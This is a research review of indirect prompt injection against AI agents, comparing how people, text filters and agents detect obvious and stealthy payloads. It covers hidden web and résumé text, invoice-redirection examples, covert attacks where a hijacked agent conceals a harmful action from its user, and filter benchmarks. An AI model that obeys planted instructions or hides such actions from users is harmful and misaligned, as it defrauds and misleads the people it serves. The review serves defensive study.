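# Obvious and stealthy prompt injection payloads: how their detectability is measured and compared

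## What is an injected payload, and who could notice it?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools to read email, open web pages or move money for a user. The attacker does not need access to the agent. They write instructions into something the agent is likely to read, such as an email or a web page, hoping to divert it from the user's task. The planted content is the payload, whatever its wording or location.

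Some injected payloads are plain commands that almost any reader would find odd. Others sit in parts of a page that no browser displays, or pass for ordinary business prose. Whether a payload is obvious or stealthy depends on the observer, because a text filter may easily find a command that no person can see. An obvious payload is therefore one that a specified observer readily recognises as an attack, and a stealthy payload is one that the observer tends to miss.

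### How an agent works

Suppose a user asks an agent with access to her mailbox and bank account to pay this month's invoice from a supplier. Her request is the user task. The model does not yet have the invoice, so it first outputs a tool call, which is a short structured request that ordinary software carries out. This one searches her inbox for the supplier's name. The software returns the matching email, and the email's text is added to the model's input, alongside the developer's instructions, the user's request and the record of the search.

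The model uses all of that text to produce its next action, which here is probably a second tool call that transfers the amount stated in the email to the account it lists. The bank's software returns a confirmation. The task is now complete, so the model writes a final answer telling the user that it has paid the invoice. In longer tasks, the model makes many tool calls and reads each result before it writes a final answer.

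The returned email is the weak point because an outsider wrote it. An attacker who writes that email gets a few paragraphs into the text the model uses to decide what to do with the bank account.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test environment for this situation, with a simulated office workspace, messaging service, travel agency and bank. In one banking task, similar to the invoice example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, while an attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The payloads are placed where outside text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email, so the agent encounters them while working on the user's task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) highlights this placement.

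### Why planted text can act as a command

Prompt injection got its name in 2022, when the attackers were mostly users trying to get a chatbot to drop its restrictions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that an application blurs the line between data and instructions when it retrieves outside material for its model. An attacker can leave a payload on a public page and wait for a search to retrieve it, or email it to someone whose assistant reads the mail.

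Other kinds of software can keep instructions separate from data. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Developers can fully prevent this by passing the visitor's text in a slot that the database engine can never interpret as an instruction. A language model has no such slot. It predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way developers fixed SQL injection.

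Developers try to mark the difference with role tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model receives one continuous stream of text and the tags label each stretch as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool. The model should use text with a tool tag as information and never follow instructions in it.

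To see whether models respect the tags, they trained small classifiers on the models' internal states to estimate which role a model assigns to a piece of text. Style mattered more than the tags. The classifiers mostly identified text that sounded like a user as user text, even inside tool tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacker succeeded in 2% of the cases where the classifiers measured the least confusion and in 70% of those where they measured the most. This large difference is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a model can give an email some of the user's authority when it is written like a user's request.

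### Who could notice, and when

Four observers have a chance to catch an attack on the invoice payment, and their chances come at different moments.

A person can notice the payload when she opens the email in her mail program, but she sees only what the program displays. She may open the email before the agent runs, a week later, or never, since a main reason for handing an inbox to an agent is not having to read it.

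An automated filter, or input screen, can check the email after the tool returns it and before the model acts on it. In one defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, a classifier inspects every tool output and stops the agent if it detects an injection. Such a screen may well receive text that the mail program never displays, depending on what the developer passes to it.

The agent could also notice the payload while it processes the email, before it chooses its next action. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. The model may recognise that the text came from a tool and so has no authority, however it is worded. Or it may match the text against attack patterns familiar from training, which helps only as long as attackers keep to those patterns. It is often hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it has noticed the payload. An agent that pays the right account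 may have recognised the attack or just carried on with the invoice.

The last observer is the user, who reads the agent's answer after the money has moved. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, point out that users tend to see only this final response. Most agent products keep a history of tool calls, but the logs are so long and complex that checking them by eye is impractical. The user may be the same person who could have opened the email, but she counts as two observers because the email and the agent's answer would show her different things.

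### One invoice, four versions

In the plainest version, the body of the email contains an open command telling any AI system that reads it to send the payment to a different account. Anyone who opens the message can see that something is wrong. A text filter can look for the explicit wording, and the agent has a good chance of recognising a familiar kind of attack, though it may still obey.

Now keep the wording and change only the formatting, so that the mail program no longer displays the command. The person sees a normal invoice. A filter that works on the underlying text receives the same words as before, so the payload is stealthy to the person and still obvious to the filter. (A filter that worked from a screenshot would miss it. But an agent that also worked only from screenshots would never receive the command in the first place.)

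This split between observers occurs in real systems. Greshake and colleagues found that when the Bing chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser read a web page, instructions on the page that were invisible to the user could steer it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV. The recruiter does not see the line, but the recruiter's screening software treats it as an instruction.

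Payloads that are hidden from people but can be found with a simple keyword search seem to be common on the live web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) drew on 1.2 billion web addresses and searched for 3,963 known phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed about 15,300 payloads, about 70% of which were in places that browsers do not render, such as the technical headers that accompany a page. That keyword search could find all of these payloads is partly a result of the method, since a search for known phrases misses any payload that avoids them. The study therefore cannot show how many of those exist.

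In the third version of the email, an ordinary-sounding sentence in full view implies that the supplier's payment details have changed, without giving any command. This is a contextual payload. It reads as a normal part of its surroundings and is harmful only because the supplier has not changed banks, a fact that isn't in the email. Someone who deals with the supplier every month might catch it, but someone unfamiliar with the supplier would not.

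A filter tuned to command-like wording has little to detect here. David C is wary of blocking known bad phrases even when the attacker does give an order, because an order can be rephrased in endless ways. The agent is supposed to take payment details from an invoice, so a rule against acting on anything in the email would stop it from doing its job.

In the fourth version, the agent redirects the payment, and its final answer mentions only that it has paid the invoice. This version differs in its outcome, which any of the three emails could produce. Dziemian and colleagues built a similar test scenario. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message contains a payload instructing it to mark a critical deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user receives a normal-looking summary without the notice. Researchers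 call this a covert success, as opposed to an overt one, where the answer reveals the attack.

### What the numbers measure

Studies of payloads report two kinds of figures that are easy to confuse: detection figures, which describe what a screen flagged, and attack success rates, which describe what an agent did after reading a payload.

A screen tested on 100 attacked emails and 100 clean ones might flag 90 of the attacked emails and 10 of the clean ones.

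| Measure | Definition | In this test |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (also recall or true-positive rate) | Share of attacked items that the screen flags | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of clean items that the screen wrongly flags | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that really carry an attack | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate) | 90% |
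| AUROC | Chance that a random attacked item scores above a random clean one | Requires the scores behind the flags |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted | Requires runs of an agent |

Precision and F1 are this high only because the test has as many attacked emails as clean ones. If the same 100 attacked emails were mixed with 10,000 clean ones, the screen would raise 90 correct flags and 1,000 false ones at the same rates. The detection rate would still be 90% and the FPR 10%, but precision would drop to about 8% and F1 to about 15%. Comparing precision or F1 across two studies therefore requires knowing the proportion of attacked items in each.

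Many screens give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold chosen by the developer. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn attacked email scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

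A detector with a high AUROC may still work poorly at the threshold a company could accept, and false alarms can make an agent less useful. The detector that Debenedetti and colleagues put in front of their agent raised so many that the agent completed markedly fewer of its ordinary tasks.

To measure the ASR, a study needs a rule for what counts as success. Debenedetti and colleagues use a program that inspects the simulated environment after the run to check, for example, whether money was transferred. They avoided using a language model as judge because a payload that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

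The success rule and the denominator can change the attack success rate (ASR) considerably. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which people could try a payload on an agent, see the response, and then decide whether to submit the payload for judging. Removing duplicates left 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. They divide successes by attempts, which gives an overall ASR of about 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%. Their success rule is also strict. In most scenarios the agent had to carry out the harmful action and keep it out of its answer, so an attack counted as a failure if the agent obeyed but told the user.

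A low ASR is therefore weak evidence that anything detected the attack. The most effective defence that Debenedetti and colleagues report lowered the ASR to 7.5% without looking for payloads. Before reading any outside text, the agent restricts itself to the tools that the user's task requires, so an agent asked to summarise emails cannot send any.

A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. In one set of tests, less capable models often looked safer because they failed to complete the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. One payload asked for the most expensive hotel in Paris and for an email containing the user's personal details. The attack scored 0%, although the agent often managed one of the two. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a partial check in AgentDojo, which also gives the agent the attacker's task on its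 own, as if the user had asked for it, to see whether the agent can do it at all.

A high detection rate also doesn't determine the ASR. If the 90% screen only writes its flags to a log, the agent still reads all 100 attacked emails and might obey every one. If the screen blocks the emails it flags, 10 still reach the agent, and the ASR over all 100 could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on how many of those 10 the agent obeys.

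## How do red-teamers sort payloads, and how do they test whether people can see them?

Red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, call a payload stealthy for at least four reasons. The text may be invisible on the screen, it may avoid giving an order, it may blend in with the surrounding text, or the agent may obey it without telling the user. These are separate scales, and the second invoice email differed from the first on only one of them: it hid its command from the reader but worded it just as bluntly. An attack success rate for "stealthy" payloads therefore means little unless the researchers also say which scale they used.

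### Four scales of stealth

Rendering visibility is whether a person sees the payload when the page or document displays normally. It is the easiest of the four to measure, because a program can mostly do it by loading the page, finding the text and checking how it appears. The result depends on the display software as well as the text, since one mail program may show text that another leaves out.

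A payload is explicit if its wording openly tells the agent to do something. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, applied this distinction to text that job applicants had hidden in their résumés. They call a command aimed at the screening model an instruction injection, and hidden professional content, such as a list of skills, a data injection. Some test sets for filters record the same distinction as a yes-or-no label.

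To judge whether a payload fits its surroundings, a person or model has to read the whole document. In *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), a scan of the public web, Google used Gemini to classify suspicious passages as either part of the page's narrative or out of place.

An explicit order can fit in perfectly well. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, mentions a software vendor's documentation that told any AI reading it to fetch an index file first. Documentation is full of instructions, so one more hardly stands out. In the other direction, a sentence about a supplier's new bank details gives no order but would look very strange in a soup recipe. (Researchers who plant attacks in skill files, the packaged instructions that some agents load, use "obvious" and "contextual" for a similar contrast.)

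Disclosure in the outcome depends on what the agent does, as in the fourth invoice email, but an attacker can try to influence it. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by the security company Forcepoint in April 2026, Sewani describes a live payload that asks for a secret key and also tells the agent not to expose the injection. The agent may not comply with that second request. In six test runs by Khodayari and colleagues, the model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

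Published taxonomies don't line up with these scales. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists 22 techniques. It divides them into delivery methods, which concern how a prompt is placed in a page, and jailbreak methods, which concern how it gets past safeguards. Most of the delivery methods affect what people see. The jailbreak methods include both persuasive wording and changes to the underlying characters. Those changes can stop a keyword search from matching a command that a person can still read.

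### People and filters miss different things

Crossing what people can see with what a filter can find gives four kinds of payload.

| | Easy for a text filter | Hard for a text filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible to people** | An open command in the body of an email | A contextual payload, such as a normal-sounding sentence that implies a false fact |
| **Hidden from people** | The same open command in text that the program does not display | Undisplayed keywords or claims that contain no command |

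The filter in this table reads extracted text and looks for command-like wording. Some payloads would change columns with a different filter. For example, an open command with altered characters is hard to catch unless the filter first restores the normal characters.

The right-hand column includes some mild material. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies self-promotional phrases that add no qualification and are meant only to make a model rate the applicant more highly. A recruiter who saw one would probably take it for ordinary boasting. A filter has even less evidence to use, because many applicants write like that without considering language models.

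### Hidden text in résumés

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on payloads that are both hidden from people and hard for text filters to catch. They worked with hireEZ, a recruitment software company, on 196,682 résumés with names and other personal details removed. One set of 83,277 covers July 2024 to November 2025, and another of 113,405 goes back to July 2019.

They built two detectors that look for hidden text first and consider its wording later. The faster one measures the size of each piece of text in the PDF, its colour against the background, and how much of it shows up when the page is drawn. About 2% of résumés fail one of these checks. A language model then reads only the suspicious excerpts and decides whether they are deliberate manipulation or an accident of formatting. The slower detector gives a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text,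 a picture of each page and the text extracted from the file. The model looks for extracted words that don't appear in the picture.

Both detectors gave valid results on 62,029 of the newer résumés, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

| Detector result | Résumés | Checked | Confirmed as deliberate hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the cheaper detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
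| Only the slower detector flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The faster detector had a precision of 86.1%, and its false alarms included decorative text, watermark fragments and odd headers. The slower one reached 92.7%, and its mistakes often occurred when the model labeled visible text as missing.

The cheaper detector flagged 2,030 résumés in the full collection, or about 1%. Zhang and colleagues call that a conservative lower bound, but this seems too strong. At 86.1% precision, nearly 300 of those flags would be false alarms, and removing them lowers the figure to about 0.9%. The detectors could also have missed more résumés than that. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found no misses, but this is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%. In the set of 61,151 résumés, 3% would be more than 1,800, compared with roughly 720 that the two detectors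 correctly found in the same set. So 1% is a reasonable estimate, but the true rate could be slightly lower or much higher.

Little of this hidden text consists of instructions. Data injections make up 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the newer set and 95.7% in the older one. About 140 résumés, or 0.07% of the collection, contain an explicit instruction, so counting only planted instructions as "prompt injection" gives a much lower figure than the headline one. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, when their target was conventional search software.

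Detectors that only read the text did badly. The researchers ran three general-purpose ones on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden text. PromptArmor caught 7% of these 100 and PromptGuard 5%. DataSentinel caught 87%, but its precision was only 0.9% because it also flagged more than 90% of the clean résumés. It was, if anything, more likely to flag a clean résumé than an attacked one. The test can't fairly rank these three against the study's own detectors, because the researchers chose the 100 attacked résumés from those that both of their detectors had flagged. It does show that a filter that looks for commands has little to detect in a hidden list of skills. Software found the same list easily by comparing the text in the file with the text visible on the page.

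It is less clear that the practice is growing. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* describes a quickly accelerating trend, but in the older and longer dataset, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% through 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The estimated monthly number of flagged résumés rose in the newer dataset, but only because there were more applications.

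### Prompts hidden in live web pages

Khodayari and colleagues worked in the opposite order, searching web pages for wording first and then checking whether it was visible. They processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as their main source. They also ran targeted searches of Censys and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet.

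The researchers' list of known phrases matched 31,206 passages. Many were harmless, such as tutorials or news articles that quoted an attack to explain it. They accepted every match in a server's technical headers because such a phrase has no normal reason to be there. They grouped the rest by wording and position, and two people reviewed the groups, opening representative pages in a browser where needed. A match counted if it functioned as an instruction to an automated reader. In Common Crawl, the researchers kept 12,075 of 27,860 matches, on 9,676 pages. That is about eight pages per million web addresses, so a randomly chosen page is very unlikely to contain such an instruction.

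For each confirmed prompt, they recorded the channel (the part of the server's response that delivered it) and the carrier (the container within that channel). Headers delivered 7,887 prompts and page bodies 7,216. Another 284 were in files that describe a whole site, such as site maps.

| Carrier | Prompts | Does a browser display it? |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers, the technical lines a server sends before the page | 7,887 | No |
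| Ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | Depends on the styling |
| Structured data, a machine-readable description for search engines and other software | 1,996 | No |
| Comments in the source code | 675 | No |
| Page metadata | 221 | Counted as no |

The rows marked "no", together with the metadata, add up to 10,779 prompts, which is the 70% that the study describes as hidden by construction. (The metadata includes eight page titles, which browsers usually do show in a tab, but eight cases make no difference here.)

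The researchers had to test whether the 4,608 prompts in ordinary page elements were visible. In January 2026, they loaded each page in an automated Chrome browser, waited 30 seconds for it to render, found the prompt and examined the element around it. They classed a prompt as non-visible if the page suppressed it, shrank it to almost nothing, clipped it, covered it, moved it out of view or gave it too little contrast with the background.

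By these rules, 2,703 prompts were non-visible and 236 were visible. The remaining 1,669 were unresolved, mostly because the prompt had disappeared from the page since October. The 2,703 non-visible prompts and those that browsers never display together make up about 87% of the total. The confirmed visible share is 1.5%, but the visible share would be about 12% if every unresolved prompt had been visible.

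Two of the rules may have caught text that people can read. One flags text with a contrast ratio below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text. Plenty of pale grey text on white backgrounds falls below that and is still readable to someone with good eyesight. Low contrast was the most common reason for classing a prompt as non-visible, with 2,397 cases. The other rule flagged 1,802 prompts for being outside the visible part of the browser window. If the check didn't allow for scrolling, a sentence at the bottom of a long page would count as hidden. Many prompts broke several rules, so the totals don't show how many were classed as non-visible because of either rule alone.

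This makes the extra 17 percentage points less certain but doesn't affect the 70%, because that figure doesn't depend on the rendering test.

A hidden prompt is not always an attack in the usual sense. In the Common Crawl portion, the site's own operator wrote 80.6% of the prompts. Across all sources, the largest group, about 8,900 prompts, is meant to disrupt an AI system's output, often by asking for nonsense. About 4,100 are meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, about 3,100 to expose automated visitors, and only 13 to extract secrets. A site owner who wants to annoy crawlers has no reason to show human visitors the message, which may explain much of the hiding.

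The prompts vary much less in wording than in purpose. 54 templates account for 95% of the prompts, and 99% of the prompts directly tell the model to drop its current task. The phrase search is more likely to find such commands, which belong in the left-hand column of the two-by-two table. The résumé detectors search for hidden payloads, so they find those in the bottom row. Neither method can find a contextual payload in plain view.

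### Why Unit 42 counts so many visible prompts

Unit 42 reports a very different mix in the attacks that Palo Alto Networks' systems observed. "Visible plaintext" is the most common delivery method, at 37.8%, followed by prompts placed in HTML attributes, at 19.8%, and text hidden by the page's styling, at 16.9%.

Unit 42's worked examples show that "visible plaintext" means people can see the prompt on the displayed page, not just that it is unencoded in the source code. Two of the twelve cases have this label, and in both the prompt appears in the page's footer. The other ten have labels for concealment, such as transparency or off-screen positioning, or for text that a script or an attribute carries.

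Unit 42 found that over a third of prompts were visible, while Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 1.5%. Headers explain some of the gap. They hold half of the prompts that Khodayari and colleagues found, but aren't among the delivery methods Unit 42 describes. Without headers, the confirmed visible share in Khodayari and colleagues' data is still only about 3%, and it would be at most 25% even if every unresolved prompt was visible.

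The definition of visibility may matter more. Both of Unit 42's visible examples are in footers, and a strict rule about the browser window could class such prompts as hidden. Khodayari and colleagues found at most 1.3% of visible prompts in footers and 69% at the top left of the header area. The same footer prompt might well count as visible in one study and hidden in the other. Unit 42 doesn't give the total behind its percentages or explain how it checked visibility, so nobody can recalculate its figure under the stricter rules.

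Nine of the ten live payloads that Sewani describes from Forcepoint's sample were hidden: four in source-code comments, four in text concealed by the page's styling, and one in metadata. The tenth was in plain view inside a content card, and Sewani suggests that its author either didn't care who saw it or expected nobody to read that part of the page. These ten are selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate what share of payloads on the web are hidden.

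The Unit 42 and Forcepoint samples also overlap, since both include a site that tries to make agents send $5,000. Unit 42 labels the site's prompt as text hidden by styling, and Forcepoint labels it as a source-code comment. Both labels mean the prompt is hidden from people, but anyone adding up techniques across the two reports would count it twice, as two different techniques.

Google scanned several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. It searched for familiar injection phrases, had Gemini classify the intent of each match and whether it fitted the page, and then had people review the results. Most of the raw matches were educational. The real injections ranged from pranks and search-engine promotion to a few crude attempts at stealing data or deleting files. Google reports a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026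 but gives no counts, so the increase may have started from a very small base. It also doesn't report how many of the injections were visible.

### Undisplayed text has to reach the model

A hidden instruction can only affect an agent if the agent's software passes it on. Saxton tested this in September 2026 with a fake council web page about bin collections. He planted six instructions in it, five hidden in different ways and one in a visible note to AI assistants. Then he asked the agents on his home system about the bins.

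Two of the six instructions never reached Saxton's system. The software that turned the page into text kept the words inside page elements and ignored the styling, so the visible note and three hidden instructions looked just like the collection days. It dropped the source-code comment and an image description because neither counts as page text. Saxton tried three routes into his system, including an agent that could write files and send email. Each time, the agent answered the question correctly, listed the four remaining instructions as untrusted and did not act on them.

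This was one page on one person's system, and another extractor might keep different parts. But a tester who counted all six instructions as resisted would be wrong about two of them, because the model never received them.

The same question applies to the compliance tests that Khodayari and colleagues ran. They sampled 100 distinct prompts, took one source page for each, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received every page in four views: plain text with the markup removed, the full HTML, the raw server response including headers, and a structured snapshot made from the rendered page. This gave 5,200 runs, or 1,300 per view. The researchers read each output to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

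| Page view | Followed the instruction | Run failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest success rate was 8.0%, or about 24 of 300 runs, for the three small models on plain text. The other groups of models had rates between 2.4% and 3.4% on plain text. Over all views and models, 81 runs succeeded, or 1.6%.

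Khodayari and colleagues think that markup protects the model by showing that a passage was hidden, a clue that plain text removes. This is plausible, and Saxton's page illustrates how it would happen. They also warn that the low rates for HTML and raw responses partly reflect failures, since those inputs were too long for some models. But the failures alone can't explain much, because excluding failed runs raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4% and the raw rate from 0.2% to about 0.3%. The true effect of the failures could be somewhat larger, since the small models followed injected instructions most often and also failed most often.

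A bigger uncertainty is whether every prompt reached the models. Removing the markup also removes headers and comments, so some of the 100 prompts may have been missing from the plain-text view. If so, 3.9% understates how often models followed the prompts they received. A snapshot of a rendered page may also leave out undisplayed text, in which case its low rate is weak evidence about structural clues. The researchers would have to report whether each prompt was in the model's input for each view to separate these explanations.

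They also recorded whether the model mentioned the injection, which the two closed-source models did in 25.1% of runs and the small models in 4.8%. Failures to mention it are again hard to interpret, because a model can't point out a prompt that the extractor dropped. The only task was also summarization. A model that follows an instruction to add odd text to a summary might not carry out a bank transfer, and the tests didn't measure that.

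### What people actually notice

Rendering tests show what a browser or PDF viewer displays, but not whether people notice it. Unit 42 says that viewers typically overlook the footer of a web page, which sounds right, but it offers no measurement. The hand checks in the résumé study don't show what people notice either, because the reviewers of flagged résumés knew which excerpt to look at, and a recruiter with a pile of applications does not.

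A limited search found no study that gave people emails, pages or documents with planted instructions and counted how many noticed, though one may exist. The nearest match was a user study in *Beware EviLLM* (2026), which concerns security flaws that an attacker slips into code through an AI assistant. Participants worked on two coding tasks with ChatGPT while the researchers secretly manipulated it. In one version, the researchers tampered with Custom Instructions, a setting that adds standing directions to a user's chats, and in the other, a malicious browser extension interfered when participants copied and pasted. Most participants spent about 30 minutes coding and 10 minutes on surveys, which asked, among other things, whether they were aware of possible errors or malicious elements in the generated code.

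That design tests whether people become suspicious of an assistant's output. Their task is more like reading an agent's final answer than opening the poisoned email, and being good at spotting an attack in one may not help much with the other.

A direct test would be fairly simple to run, but the instructions to participants would need care, because people who know they are looking for planted text will read footers and pale grey print much more closely than ordinary visitors do. Until someone runs such a test, the rendering figures give only an upper limit on how many payloads people notice. Almost nobody will notice text that their software doesn't display. For the 236 prompts that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed as visible, the share of visitors who noticed them could be anything from none to all.

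## Do automated filters catch explicit instructions more often than implied ones?

Automated filters usually catch explicit instructions more often than implied ones, though wording is only part of the reason. In a benchmark that labels both kinds, the best single text filter caught 46% of explicit instructions and none of the implied ones. But filters also miss many explicit instructions that don't resemble the attacks they learned from, and some implied text is hard to identify as an attack without knowing what the user asked for.

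### How filters decide

The simplest filter uses a general-purpose model. PromptArmor, which did badly on hidden résumé text, prompts a model such as GPT-4o to check whether each piece of text contains an injection, and flags the text if the answer is yes.

Known-answer detection also prompts a model, but it tells the model to repeat a random secret string and ignore the text that follows, rather than asking for a verdict on that text. If the string is missing from the output, the filter flags the text, because something in it presumably diverted the model. An implied payload may contain no instruction for the model to follow, so this method is unlikely to catch one.

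An embedding classifier turns text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Developers train a small classifier to separate the embeddings of known attacks from those of clean text. The classifier takes little compute to run, but it works best on text that resembles its training examples.

Developers can also fine-tune a language model, training it further on labelled examples until it outputs the label itself. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 works this way. DataSentinel starts from known-answer detection and fine-tunes the model to resist a simulated attacker that is learning to evade it.

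An ensemble runs several filters on the same text. Some ensembles flag the text if any filter does, which catches more attacks but also includes every filter's false alarms. Others flag it only if a majority of the filters do.

Image detectors apply the same ideas to pictures and screenshots, and JailGuard adds another. It makes several altered copies of an image, has a model describe each one, and flags the image if the descriptions differ too much. The rationale is that a finely tuned pixel pattern tends to stop working when the image changes a little.

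### Explicit and implied text in WAInjectBench

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, ran 12 detectors of these kinds on attacks against web agents, six on text and six on images. Their text set has 991 malicious segments from five published attack methods and 2,707 clean segments. Both groups include forum comments, emails, image captions and pieces of web interface. Two annotators examined the malicious segments, and a segment counted as explicit only if both agreed that it contained an explicit instruction. This gave 601 explicit segments and 390 implied ones.

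None of the detectors had been trained on attacks against web agents. The detection rates below are averages of the published results for each attack method, weighted by number of segments.

| Text detector | Explicit (601) | Implied (390) | FPR (2,707 clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| PromptArmor | 45.6% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Embedding classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
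| Prompt Guard 2 | 12.5% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| DataSentinel | 30.0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Ensemble, any flag counts | 47.9% | 4.4% | 1.7% |

Two of these detectors caught nothing, so their results can't show whether wording affects detection. Known-answer detection should have flagged at least some of the explicit instructions, but its model evidently kept repeating the secret string. The embedding classifier had an AUROC of 0.52, so a different threshold would hardly have helped.

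The other three filters all detected explicit instructions more often than implied ones. PromptArmor's detection rate over all 991 segments is 27.7%, but this combines both kinds of payload, so it isn't the rate for either one and would change with the proportion of each.

This comparison is confounded by attack method, however, because all 390 implied segments come from two methods, while the other three supply only explicit ones. One of the two alters a product image so that captioning software writes the caption the attacker wants, which yields 204 implied segments. The other adds an element to a web form to get the agent to enter the user's personal details, which yields 186. A detector that did poorly on captions and form elements for any reason would therefore appear worse at detecting implied instructions.

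Both methods also have explicit segments, so it is possible to compare the two kinds within each method.

| Detector | Captions, explicit (94) | Captions, implied (204) | Form elements, explicit (62) | Form elements, implied (186) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 40% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 13% | 8% | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 10% | 0% | 98% | 0% |

For form elements, the gap is as wide as possible. For captions it is smaller, and for Prompt Guard 2 it could be due to chance (12 of 94 against 17 of 204). In the samples that Liu and colleagues print, the explicit form text is a long warning in capital letters, and the implied one is a short label like those on any form. A filter could therefore tell them apart by tone or length rather than by whether the instruction is explicit.

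Liu and colleagues also ran a smaller test that comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. They took the 84 malicious posts from one of the all-explicit methods and rewrote them by hand, removing the explicit instructions but keeping the attacker's aim. PromptArmor detected 59 of the original posts (70%) but only 30 of the rewritten ones (36%). In the main test it detected 51 of the same 84 originals, so its results seem to vary between runs, but not by enough to explain the drop. They don't report how well the rewritten posts redirected an agent, so the rewriting may also have made the posts less effective.

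PromptArmor caught 30 of the 84 rewritten posts (36%), so text without commands can still be detected. It caught none of the 390 implied captions and form elements, and probably missed some of them because they contain so little to catch. One printed caption gives a false price for a product, which can't be recognised as false without knowing the real price. A label saying where to type an address is harmless on an honest form.

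Explicit wording doesn't guarantee detection either. The text ensemble caught three of the 216 pop-up segments, all of which contain an explicit instruction. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the additional text around the instruction. The sample they print is also very short and asks for a click on a numbered element, much as ordinary interface text does. The pop-ups make up more than a third of the explicit set. Without them, PromptArmor's detection rate on explicit text would be 71%.

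When Liu and colleagues retrained the embedding classifier on half of the malicious forum posts, it caught 90% of the other half but still caught no attacks made with any other method. The classifier seems to have learned what those posts look like but little about instructions in general.

The false-positive rates are low partly because they apply to single segments. A web page has many segments, and one false alarm can stop the agent. Liu and colleagues estimate that the text ensemble's 2.5% false-positive rate on comments would rise to about 15.5% per page, given an average of 6.7 segments per page and independent errors.

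### Visible and imperceptible changes to images

The image set has 2,022 malicious and 948 clean images. In 941 of the malicious images, the attacker has added visible content, such as a post, a pop-up or a form element. The other 1,081 have pixel changes too slight for people to perceive, either in a product photo or across the page.

| Image detector | Visible change (941) | Imperceptible change (1,081) | FPR (948 clean) |
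|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 81.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, prompted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JailGuard | 6.5% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Embedding classifier | 2.2% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, fine-tuned | 36.0% | 7.6% | 9.3% |
| Ensemble, any flag counts | 87.4% | 17.0% | 13.8% |

GPT-4o did well wherever there was text to read. It caught 75% of the pop-up screenshots, while the text detectors missed nearly all of the same pop-ups. Liu and colleagues think this is because a pop-up changes the page's layout, which is visible in a screenshot but not in a text segment.

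The ensemble's 17% detection rate on imperceptible changes overstates how well it detects them. On screenshots, it flagged 12% to 13% of the images with imperceptible changes and 16.8% of the clean ones, so its flags there don't help distinguish the two. It did somewhat better on individual product photos, flagging 29% of the altered ones and 4% of the clean ones.

This part of the benchmark has its own confound. All 941 visible changes contain an explicit instruction, because Liu and colleagues left out screenshots of the implied form elements. The table therefore compares readable commands with pixel noise and can't show how an image detector would handle a visible contextual payload.

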